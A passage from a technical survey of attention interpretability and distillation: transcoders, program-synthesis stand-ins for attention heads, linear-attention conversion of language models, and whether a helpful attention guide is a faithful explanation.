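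Low divergence in every head is good evidence of a match, but high divergence is ambiguous because, as Li and colleagues point out, two models can divide the same work differently between their heads. To average over a whole picture, one model might use a single head that attends everywhere, while another uses one head for the top half and one for the bottom. A head-by-head comparison would make these models look very different.

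If the student's attention matches the teacher's but the student does badly, the next step is to check whether the student's design is compatible with that attention. The experimenter trains a standard student and a student with the teacher's extra parts, each with and without the teacher's attention, for four runs in total. Without the two runs that omit the teacher's attention, the experimenter could mistake the effect of a generally better or worse design for an effect of the attention. If the student's attention doesn't match the teacher's, the same four runs can show whether the parts missing from the standard student are the reason.

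The experimenter should test on shifted data last, because poor results there are weak evidence about the teacher's attention if the student never acquired it or couldn't use it. Before this test, the models should complete their training schedules, and the experimenter should compare them at equal accuracy. To learn whether the attention explains the teacher's behaviour, the experimenter would also need to measure agreement between the student and teacher on the shifted inputs, which requires a teacher that has already learned the task.

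## Simpler stand-ins for parts of language models

In the experiments on classifiers and vision transformers, researchers trained a complete second network and gave it the teacher's attention. With language models, they more often replace one kind of component inside the trained model and leave the rest unchanged. The remaining parts do not retrain, so they cannot learn a new way to do the task, whereas a classifier retrained with uniform attention weights can. Some researchers have kept the attention and simplified the feed-forward networks, and others have replaced attention weights with the output of short programs.

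### Replacing the feed-forward networks

Individual units of a feed-forward network often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the feed-forward networks of two language models with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a large set of learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as being inside an acronym. Each feature reads the hidden state in one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the hidden state in layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the transcoder's output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

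$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat{y}^\ell$ close to the output $y^\ell$ of the original feed-forward network, and a penalty on active features limits them to roughly a hundred per token.

With the transcoder in place, the attention layers still compute their own weights, but from slightly different hidden states. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out trivial cases, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Because the original was right on every test prompt, agreement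 here is the same as accuracy, and the 50% figure doesn't measure whether the replacement repeats the original's mistakes.

To study a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a second version, the local replacement model, for one prompt at a time. They take the attention weights from the original model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed, along with the divisors that normalise the hidden states. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder missed:

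$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

If the feed-forward network outputs (2, 1) and the transcoder outputs (1.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). With these error terms added, the local replacement model reproduces every hidden state and output of the original exactly.

The exact match is not evidence that the features explain anything, because a transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, with an error term of (2, 1). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also attributes the match to error terms that absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a garbled request for malware. Nearly everything active on the garbled words was an error term, and they could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

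Changing something in both models and comparing the effects is more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The features therefore describe the original model's computation fairly well across a few layers, but less well across the whole model.

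### What fixed attention leaves out

Fixed attention weights make the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at an earlier token, and a head gives that token a weight of 0.7. If the head's value and output matrices turn each unit of the feature into 1.5 units of input for a later feature, the contribution is $2 \times 0.7 \times 1.5 = 2.1$. A feature's total input is the sum of such contributions, so researchers can trace an answer back through the model.

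In the original model, however, the earlier feature may also affect the attention weight. If halving the feature's activation lowered the weight to 0.4, the contribution would fall to 0.6. The local replacement model would predict 1.05, because its weight stays at 0.7.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made their analysis "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The analysis attributed the answer "B" to features at the tokens of option B, but it didn't explain why the model chose that option. The model had made the choice by attending to option B, and the analysis took the attention weights as fixed. Attention copy can have the same problem.

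Kamath and colleagues, who traced the "Aunt Sally" example described earlier, applied their method to this question too. It relies on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two hidden states with a matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. If each hidden state is approximately a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

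Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the activations of features $a$ and $b$ at the attending and attended positions, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the features' directions. The remainder contains the terms that involve a constant or an error.

For the question about the war, the largest terms involved a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of option B. The heads responsible tended to attend to this feature in any context, and more strongly when the text required a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the feature's role by suppressing it at option B and adding it to option A or C, which changed the model's answer.

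Another of their examples shows how much of a computation can take place in attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, only where these heads compute their attention, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", so a student model given these attention maps would also be given the answer.

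The method explains attention scores, but each attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions through the softmax. The method also did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) applies a related approach to models from the Llama and Qwen families, dividing the scores among a small number of interpretable directions.

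Another option is to make the attention simpler before analysing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the measured influence on this version's outputs took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than for ordinary GPT-2. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

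### Replacing attention with many simpler heads

Transcoders can replace feed-forward networks, but attention layers have proved harder to replace. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but serious training problems led them to move on to other methods. They also tried to rebuild attention maps from simple pairs of query and key features, but could not match the maps closely with a reasonably small number of active features.

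He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a similar idea. Each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads. For each layer, they trained about 32,000 small heads that each write in a single direction, with only 128 active at a time. When the model processes "36+62=", three of these heads carry the first number to the end of the text. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines such heads with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, so that both halves of every layer have a more readable stand-in.

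In the smaller model Pythia-160M, He and colleagues reported a unit that attends to earlier uses of "you" and is split almost equally between two original heads. About 25% of the learned units were spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues found something similar in another stand-in. When they restricted each of its features to a single head, it usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A description of one head's attention map may therefore cover only part of a function, or parts of several.

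### Writing a program for each head

The simplest stand-in for an attention head is a fixed rule. Around 2020, translation researchers trained transformers in which most encoder heads followed set patterns, such as attending to the previous word, with little or no loss in translation quality. Those models learned to work with the fixed patterns from the start, so their success did not explain how heads work in an ordinary model.

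Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead looked for rules that reproduce the heads of models that others had already trained. The rule for each head is a Python program that takes a text and returns an attention map. Linear attention also replaces the usual attention computation, but it does so to save computing time, whereas a person can read these programs.

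1. Run the model on texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record the head's attention maps.
2. Summarise the strongest weights as pairs of tokens, and give the summary to another language model with instructions to write a program that predicts the map.
3. Run the program on sample texts and score its maps against the real ones. A program that does not run scores zero.
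4. Show the language model the program's best and worst results and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version scores higher on texts not used for writing it.

The programs could use standard software for analysing grammar, so a rule might refer to a word's role in the sentence as well as its position. Hayes and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 1,664 of these programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, for about $150 in total.

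A program has no access to the model's hidden states, so its maps, unlike copied maps, cannot contain results from earlier layers. If a program reproduces a map, it does so from the text alone, in steps that anyone can inspect.

### Calculating the overlap

The score is intersection over union (IoU). For a real map $A$ and a predicted map $\hat{A}$, it adds up the smaller of the two weights in every cell and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

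$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

The table shows an invented head's attention on the three-word text "Lily smiled again" and compares it with a program that always puts all the attention on the first word. In models such as GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

| Attending word | Head's weights | Program's weights | Sum of smaller | Sum of larger |
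|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| smiled | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| again | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The overlap is $2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71$. The first row would match for any program, because the first word can attend only to itself. Without that row the overlap would be 0.60, but the difference shrinks in longer texts.

Since every row sums to one, the overlap depends only on the average share of weight that the two maps have in common. If that share is $s$, then

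$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

An overlap of 60% therefore means that the maps share 75% of their weight, and an overlap of 99% means that they share 99.5%.

### How well the programs fit

For each head, Hayes and colleagues tried every program in the library, including those written for other heads, and kept the one with the highest overlap. The best program had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Choosing from the whole library raised mean overlap from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. The language model that wrote the programs was evidently not very good at describing the particular head it was shown, but its programs together formed a useful catalogue of common patterns.

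Elsewhere, the paper gives higher averages of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, and does not explain the difference. The best fits reached 99%, but a substantial fraction of heads stayed below 60%. The programs fit most heads poorly in BERT, where tokens can also attend to later ones. On average, the chosen programs clearly beat uniform attention and two kinds of random attention in all four models.

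Many of the programs that fit well are simple, and a large share of GPT-2's heads matched ones that attend mainly to the first token. In language models, the first token is often an attention sink, which draws heavy attention whatever the text is about. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that these tokens have much smaller value vectors than others. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that isn't needed can keep its output small by putting most of its weight on such a token.

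This makes a high overlap weaker evidence that a program reproduces a head's output. Suppose the value vector of "Lily" in the example is zero. The head's output at "again" then comes entirely from "smiled" and "again", which have weights of 0.1 and 0.2. The program leaves out both words, so despite its overlap of 0.71 with the head, its output is zero, the same as if the head were deleted.

### What happens to the predictions

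Hayes and colleagues tested the programs inside a model by replacing a head's attention map with the program's output while the model processed a text. The head kept its own value and output matrices. They replaced heads' maps in descending order of overlap.

They first measured perplexity on TinyStories, the source of the texts for the programs. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT, which means that the typical probability of the right token fell by about 14%.

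Hayes and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as science, everyday physics and social situations. Replacing up to 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly lower the scores. They conclude that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of those heads.

The test could have missed a moderate loss, because each benchmark had only 200 questions. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Also, the scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with the original model.

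### Captured or dispensable

A more basic objection is that unchanged scores may only show that the model did not need those heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers removed heads from translation models in 2019 with little loss. In their own experiments on 14 newer models, they could set the output of more than 12% of heads to zero on average, choosing the heads separately for each input, and keep accuracy on the benchmark MMLU within 1% of the original.

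In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced attention scores with random noise in selected layers of models that process images and text. In Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, results on seven benchmarks changed by between −0.4 and +1.2 points. If unchanged task scores were the test of faithfulness, the noise would count as a faithful stand-in, even though it explains nothing about where the model attends.

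Hayes and colleagues ran two controls, replacing the same heads in the same order. In one, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that attends to the first token. In the other, they set each head's output to zero. The table shows the expected result of each replacement for a head that does useful work and for one that normally adds almost nothing.

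| Replacement | Head that does useful work | Head that adds almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate program | little change | little change |
| Output set to zero | worse predictions | little change |
| Wrong program | worse predictions | often worse predictions |

Only zeroing a head shows whether it is dispensable. A wrong program can do harm even in a dispensable head, because it moves attention from the first token to words with large value vectors, and the head then adds output that later layers do not normally receive. In the experiment, wrong programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced. With a quarter of the heads replaced, Llama-3B scored 48% on PIQA and 52% on COPA, where guessing would give 50%. These results show that the choice of program matters, but they would look much the same if the right programs only prevented dispensable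 heads from adding disruptive output.

The question-answering results look less favourable when compared with zeroing the heads. In GPT-2, zeroing heads and replacing them with programs gave nearly identical scores until about half the heads had been zeroed or replaced. In TinyLlama, this held until about a third. For GPT-2, this covers the whole range in which the programs seemed to work without loss, so its scores are no evidence that the programs capture what the heads do. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the two interventions are interchangeable for the most removable heads.

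The perplexity results support the programs more strongly. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable for roughly the first quarter of heads, after which the programs did better. Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads with the highest overlap are largely attention sinks, and that the programs' benefit comes from heads replaced later.

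One way to express that benefit is the share of the damage from zeroing that the programs prevent:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{zero}} - P_{\text{program}}}{P_{\text{zero}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

where $P$ is the perplexity in each condition. If the original model has a perplexity of 10, and it rises to 11 with programs and 15 with zeroed heads, the programs prevent 80% of the damage. If zeroing also gives 11, they prevent none of it, although the result with programs is the same. When zeroing does no damage at all, $R$ is undefined, and the experiment cannot test the programs.

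Zeroing a head's output is also an imperfect control. A head may add roughly the same vector to every text, and later layers may rely on it. Removing that vector harms the model's performance, and a program could prevent this harm without capturing how the head responds to different texts. An experimenter could check for this by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts. It would also be useful to compare the programs with a baseline that inserts the same first-token program into every head. If the more elaborate programs did no better, their extra rules would not be improving the model's performance.

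Heads can also compensate for one another. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to suppress the "Aunt Sally" behaviour, and they suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. A head may therefore look dispensable when it is zeroed alone, even though it normally performs the function being tested. Zeroing heads in groups, as Hayes and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem.

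The method for choosing heads could also be improved. Replacing the best-fitting heads first favours those dominated by attention sinks, which are easy to predict and easy to remove. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the size of a head's output was the most reliable sign of whether the model needed it. Looking only at attention to the first token missed inactive heads that made up more than 7% of the total. Replacing the heads with the largest outputs first would test the programs on heads the model is more likely to need.

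Whether a head is dispensable also depends on the text. Guo and colleagues describe a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends to the first token. On Wikipedia, a program that always attends to the first token would fit this head well, and zeroing the head would do no harm, but both results would be misleading about its role in code. Hayes and colleagues fitted their programs to children's stories. Comparing the effects of replacing heads with programs and zeroing them on code and other kinds of text would show how many of the heads they studied also depend on the text in this way.

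## Training linear attention to imitate softmax attention

Unlike Hayes and colleagues, researchers who replace ordinary (softmax) attention with linear attention aim to save computing time. With softmax attention, a language model must store the key and value of every earlier token and compare each new token with all of them, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Converting a model this way can show that a simpler calculation reproduces what softmax attention does, but the converted model is usually no easier for a person to understand.

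### Replacing the exponential

Softmax attention weights position $j$ in proportion to $\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$. Linear attention replaces this exponential with $\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns a query or key into a list of numbers called features. The output at position $i$ is then

$$\hat{o}_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top S_i}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)$$

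The model can keep $S$ and $z$ as running totals, adding each new token's contribution and then discarding that token's key and value. The memory needed for the totals therefore doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

No finite list of features reproduces the exponential exactly. A simple approximation uses the features $(1, q)$ and $(1, k)$, whose dot product is 1 plus the score, the first two terms of the exponential's series. Suppose a query has a score of 4 with one position and 0 with another. Under softmax, the weights are proportional to $e^4 = 54.6$ and 1, so the first position gets 0.982. Under the approximation, they are proportional to 5 and 1, so it gets 0.833. The error is much worse when there are many other positions.

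| Calculation | Weight against one position with score 0 | Weight against 99 such positions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.982 | 0.355 |
| 1 + score | 0.833 | 0.048 |
| 1 + score + score²/2 | 0.929 | 0.116 |

The third term helps, but for keys with 128 components it raises the number of features from 129 to more than 8,000. The two-term version can also produce negative weights, since a score of −4 becomes −3.

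Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*, analysed how many features a layer needs when they are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number is proportional to

$$N_\lambda = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the tolerated error, and each $\mu_i$ measures how much the exponential varies along one independent pattern in the layer's inputs. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu_i$ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.001, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, or about 2, so the third pattern adds little. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, the best number of features varied substantially between layers, so some layers' attention is easier to imitate than others'.

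### Learning the features

A method called Hedgehog, published in 2024, learns the feature map from the trained model. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, give its form as

$$\phi(x) = \big[\text{softmax}(Wx),\ \text{softmax}(-Wx)\big]$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. This softmax runs over the features of a single token, not over positions, so the running totals still work. All the features are positive, and training can make them sharper by enlarging $W$.

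For example, the query (2, 0) has scores of 4 and 0 with the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2), without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If $W$ multiplies each component by 2.35, the Hedgehog features give the first key a weight of 0.982, the same as the softmax. But the same $W$ is used for every query. For the query (1, 0), the scores are 2 and 0, and the features give the first key a weight of 0.905, while the softmax gives it 0.881.

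*Flexformer* (2026) compared learned and fixed features in RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the GLUE language tasks. Replacing its attention with fixed random features and then fine-tuning severely reduced performance. Hedgehog and another learned feature map recovered nearly all of the lost performance. However, only the models with learned features went through attention distillation before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the learned features and how much from the distillation.

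In Zhang and colleagues' version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the feature maps have about 16.8 million trainable parameters, which give no readable rule for where a head attends.

### Two stages of training

Conversions usually begin by training each new layer to match the one it replaces. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the original model processes a text, and each linear attention layer receives the same input as the softmax layer at its position. Training reduces the squared difference between their outputs. In the second stage, the converted model runs as a whole, and training brings its next-token probabilities $p_S$ close to the teacher's $p_T$:

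$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layers}} = \sum_{\ell, i} \lVert o_{\ell i} - \hat{o}_{\ell i} \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big[p_T(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big]$$

Some projects, including Zhang and colleagues', train the student in the second stage to predict the actual next token in the text. This teaches the student to predict text well but does not directly reward it for repeating the teacher's mistakes.

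In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what each stage contributes. They converted Pythia-1B, a language model with a perplexity of 13.86, into a form of Mamba, an architecture closely related to linear attention. With the same total amount of training text, perplexity was 25.71 after layer matching alone and 15.74 after fine-tuning alone. The best combination used a tenth of the text for layer matching and reached 14.01.

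Because almost the entire model can adapt in the second stage, the final score is weaker evidence that the new layers imitate the old ones. Zhang and colleagues allowed much less adaptation, training only small corrections to the attention matrices. With Hedgehog features, the converted Llama 3 8B then did no better than guessing on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many subjects. It scored 24.2%, compared with 66.6% for the original.

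A model that used softmax attention for the most recent 64 tokens and linear attention for the rest scored 52.8%. The same design scored 45.8% without layer matching, so most of the improvement came from keeping some softmax attention. Layer matching mattered far more in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the converted model scored 67.7% with it and 28.7% without it. The original model scored 78.8%.

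### Matching maps or outputs

Hedgehog's original training matched attention maps, as did the attention distillation between vision transformers described earlier. Zhang and colleagues match outputs instead, mainly because a map has $n^2$ weights for a text of $n$ tokens, while the number of outputs grows only in proportion to $n$.

The two targets also penalise different errors. If a token's value vector is close to zero, as it often is for an attention sink, moving a little weight from it to another such token hardly changes the output. Map matching penalises this error as much as moving the same weight between tokens with large, different value vectors. Output matching barely penalises it, but can also give a low penalty to quite different weights that happen to produce the same average. Such coincidences are hard to reproduce consistently across the many texts that one feature map has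 to handle, and Zhang and colleagues report that output matching recovered the attention weights about as well as map matching.

*Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two targets in small vision transformers, using five strengths of each loss on three datasets. For two kinds of linear attention whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, the best results with each target were comparable. For a third kind, InLine, map matching was consistently worse.

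InLine's weights sum to one but can be negative. For scores $s_{ij}$ with an average of $\bar{s}_i$ over $N$ positions, the weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\big(s_{ij} + 1 - \bar{s}_i\big)$$

Scores of 4 and 0 therefore give weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Softmax can't produce such weights, so pulling InLine's map towards the teacher's restricts how InLine can produce the right output. Two other designs in the study never compute a map, so outputs are the only possible target. A converted model can thus reproduce the effect of the teacher's attention without having attention weights to compare with the teacher's.

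The study also tested which of the teacher's weights are a useful starting point. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for two kinds of ViT-B student, each trained with and without a loss that matches attention outputs. One uses linear attention with a fixed feature map, ReLU, which sets negative components to zero. The other, TTT, replaces attention with a small model that it fits to each image's keys and values. The softmax model scored 81.8%.

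| Weights taken from the teacher | ReLU | ReLU, outputs matched | TTT | TTT, outputs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Attention | 75.6 | 79.9 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Feed-forward | 80.2 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| All | 80.8 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 83.2 |

Initializing both students with the teacher's attention matrices, which were suited to the softmax, lowered their accuracy even though all weights continued to train. Matching outputs closed about 55% of the gap between the ReLU student and the softmax model, and copying the feed-forward networks closed about 70%.

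The TTT student was more accurate than the softmax model even when it received nothing from that model, so matching the teacher's accuracy is not evidence that a student has imitated the teacher's attention. Qin and colleagues did not report how often the students chose the same class as the teacher.

### What converted language models lose

Scores on short commonsense questions are poor evidence of successful imitation. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) found that a model that could attend only to the latest 16 tokens still did well on these questions, but did badly on RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in a long text. Finding one item among thousands requires sharp attention, which linear attention approximates worst. The running total $S$ also has a fixed size, so values stored under similar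 keys get mixed together.

Many conversions therefore keep softmax attention in some layers. To choose these layers, Li, Yang and colleagues first converted every layer, then restored one softmax layer at a time, retrained briefly and measured how close the predictions came to the teacher's. They kept softmax attention where restoring it helped most. When an eighth of the layers in Qwen2.5-3B kept softmax attention, the RULER score was 0.662 with this choice and 0.441 with evenly spaced layers. With a quarter of the layers, the scores were 0.863 and 0.690. Commonsense scores came close to the teacher's with a single softmax layer.

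The ranking of layers depends on the kind of linear attention as well as on the teacher. The researchers repeated the selection with two kinds, and for a budget of nine layers the choices typically differed in two or three. One kind scored 0.841 on RULER with the layers selected using the other kind, but only 0.692 with the layers selected using its own. So the method finds layers that are hard for a particular replacement to imitate, and it can miss a better set.

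A student's average prediction quality can stay close to its teacher's even when it is worse at recalling earlier words, because the tokens that require such recall have little weight in an average over ordinary text. The Mamba student of Moudgil and colleagues had a perplexity only 1% above its teacher's, but it scored 32.7% on Lambada, compared with 42.1% for the teacher. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and in about 80% of the passages that word has already appeared.

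*Stuck on "A"* (Bao, 2026) describes a more surprising failure in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 21 of its 28 attention layers converted. After both stages, the student's typical probability for the right next token was about 12% lower than the teacher's. On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test, the student scored 28.8%, compared with 50.6% for the teacher and 25% for guessing.

To find out whether the student had lost the knowledge, Bao wrote 161 new questions and asked each one four times, with the right answer under a different letter each time. The student chose "A" 81% of the time and gave the same letter in all four versions of 106 questions. A short extra stage, which matched the teacher's answers on multiple-choice, translation and poetry questions, raised the C-Eval score to 41.3%. Much of the knowledge had apparently survived, but the student could no longer connect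 it to the right letter. The result comes from one model and one training run.

### How small errors accumulate

During layer matching, every new layer receives the original model's hidden states. In the finished model, it receives hidden states that earlier converted layers have already changed. If each layer adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the incoming error by at most $a$, the error after layer $\ell$ satisfies

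$$e_\ell \le a\, e_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and 32 layers, the limit is just under 10% if $a = 0.9$, 32% if $a = 1$ and about 200% if $a = 1.1$. The layer-matching loss measures only $\varepsilon$. When Zhang and colleagues trained all layers together, they found that the squared error of later layers could be 200 times that of earlier ones, though larger output vectors may account for part of this difference.

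Davey and Broman (2026), in *SilverSpoon-KD*, give an extreme example from a test that halved the width of GPT-2's feed-forward networks without changing its attention type. Matching each block separately gave a perplexity of 245,281, and two further stages of training on the whole model reduced it to 93. When they converted GPT-2's attention, matching the attention layers separately and then fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 52.0, compared with 53.5 without distillation. This was the only distillation method that helped, and each result comes from a single run.

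Errors also accumulate when a model generates text. Both training stages normally use fixed texts, so a bad prediction does not affect the next input. During generation, a wrong token becomes part of the text and enters the running totals, where it can affect every later prediction. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of sending the text off course, 37% of texts would still be on course after 1,000 tokens, and fewer than 1% after 5,000.

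*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, September 2026) reported that students trained in the usual two stages could collapse into repetitive or unrelated text when they generated freely. Bao reports that Kostelec and Guo had already found a student that was within 0.2 points of its teacher when scored by the probability it assigned to given answers, but 20.8 points behind when it had to write the answers itself.

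Raje and colleagues added a third stage in which the student generates its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. They converted 27 of the 36 attention layers in Qwen3-4B and compared this stage with continued training on fixed texts.

| Text used in the third stage (400 million tokens) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 78.1 | 17.1 |
| Written by the teacher | 80.0 | 17.5 |
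| Written by the student | 87.0 | 33.3 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the difference on the 500 MATH problems is about three standard errors. The teacher's own text helped little, which supports the view that the student has to learn to recover from its own mistakes. The student-written condition also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, and this change in the loss may have contributed to its better results.

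After 2 billion tokens of this training, the student, like its teacher, found every item in nearly all the retrieval tests, at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. The best earlier conversion in the comparison kept 68% of its teacher's retrieval score. The student did worse than its teacher in mathematics, scoring 92.0% against 96.4% on MATH-500 and 52.5% against 73.8% on AIME 2024. It also kept only 87% of the teacher's performance on commonsense questions.

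A second student, converted from the 7-billion-parameter MiMo, scored 84.8% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for its teacher. Even a conversion that improves a score therefore changes some of the original model's behaviour.

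## Whether a useful guide is a faithful explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word student scored higher with the LSTM's attention weights than with equal or self-learned ones. This result doesn't establish that the weights also explain the LSTM's predictions. Two invented cases show that helping a student and explaining the teacher's predictions can each occur without the other. In both cases, the teacher is a classifier with one attention layer. Its output layer turns each hidden state $h_i$ into a number $u_i = \theta \cdot h_i$, and the probability of a positive review is $\hat{y} = \sigma(\sum_i \alpha_i u_i)$.

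### A helpful guide that the teacher does not need

Suppose the teacher's BiLSTM has encoded its prediction for the negative review "lovely music, dull film" in every hidden state, so each one gives −2.

| Word | Teacher's number | Teacher's attention weight | Student's word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | −2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| music | −2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| dull | −2 | 0.70 | −2 |
| film | −2 | 0.05 | 0 |

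The teacher's weighted average is −2 whatever the weights, which gives a probability of 0.12. A word-by-word student with equal weights gets an average of 0 and a probability of 0.5, which favors neither label. With the teacher's weights, its average is −1 and the probability falls to 0.27, which gives the correct label. The weights therefore improve the student's prediction even though they have no effect on the teacher's.

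Ordinary training could produce such a teacher. The gradient of the loss for the attention score $e_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (\hat{y} - y)\,\alpha_i\Big(u_i - \sum_k \alpha_k u_k\Big)$$

When all the $u_i$ are equal, the bracket is zero and training stops changing the attention. If the attention layer learned to pick out sentiment words early on, and the BiLSTM later spread the evidence across positions, the weights would still reflect the earlier stage of training.

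In this case the heat map still highlights a word that mattered, because the BiLSTM relied on "dull". Now suppose the review also ends with the rating "3/10", and the BiLSTM bases its prediction on the rating instead. The attention weights could be almost the same, and the student would do just as well with them, but deleting "dull" would no longer affect the BiLSTM's prediction. We therefore can't use the student's score to tell these two BiLSTMs apart.

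Some real classifiers come close to this. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder gave trained BiLSTMs equal attention weights without retraining them, and F1 on SST fell by only 2.8 points, from 84.2. The drop was smaller in deeper networks, at 0.7 points on SST and 1.2 on IMDB with three LSTM layers. On AG News, even shuffling the weights of a three-layer network lowered F1 by only 0.1. Running the guide test on these three-layer teachers would show whether weights that a teacher hardly needs can still help a student.

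### A faithful guide that the student cannot use

In the review "Never funny.", the other teacher puts all its attention on the full stop, whose hidden state summarises the sentence. The hidden states give 0 for "never", 4 for "funny" and −3 for the full stop.

| Attention | Weighted average | Probability of positive |
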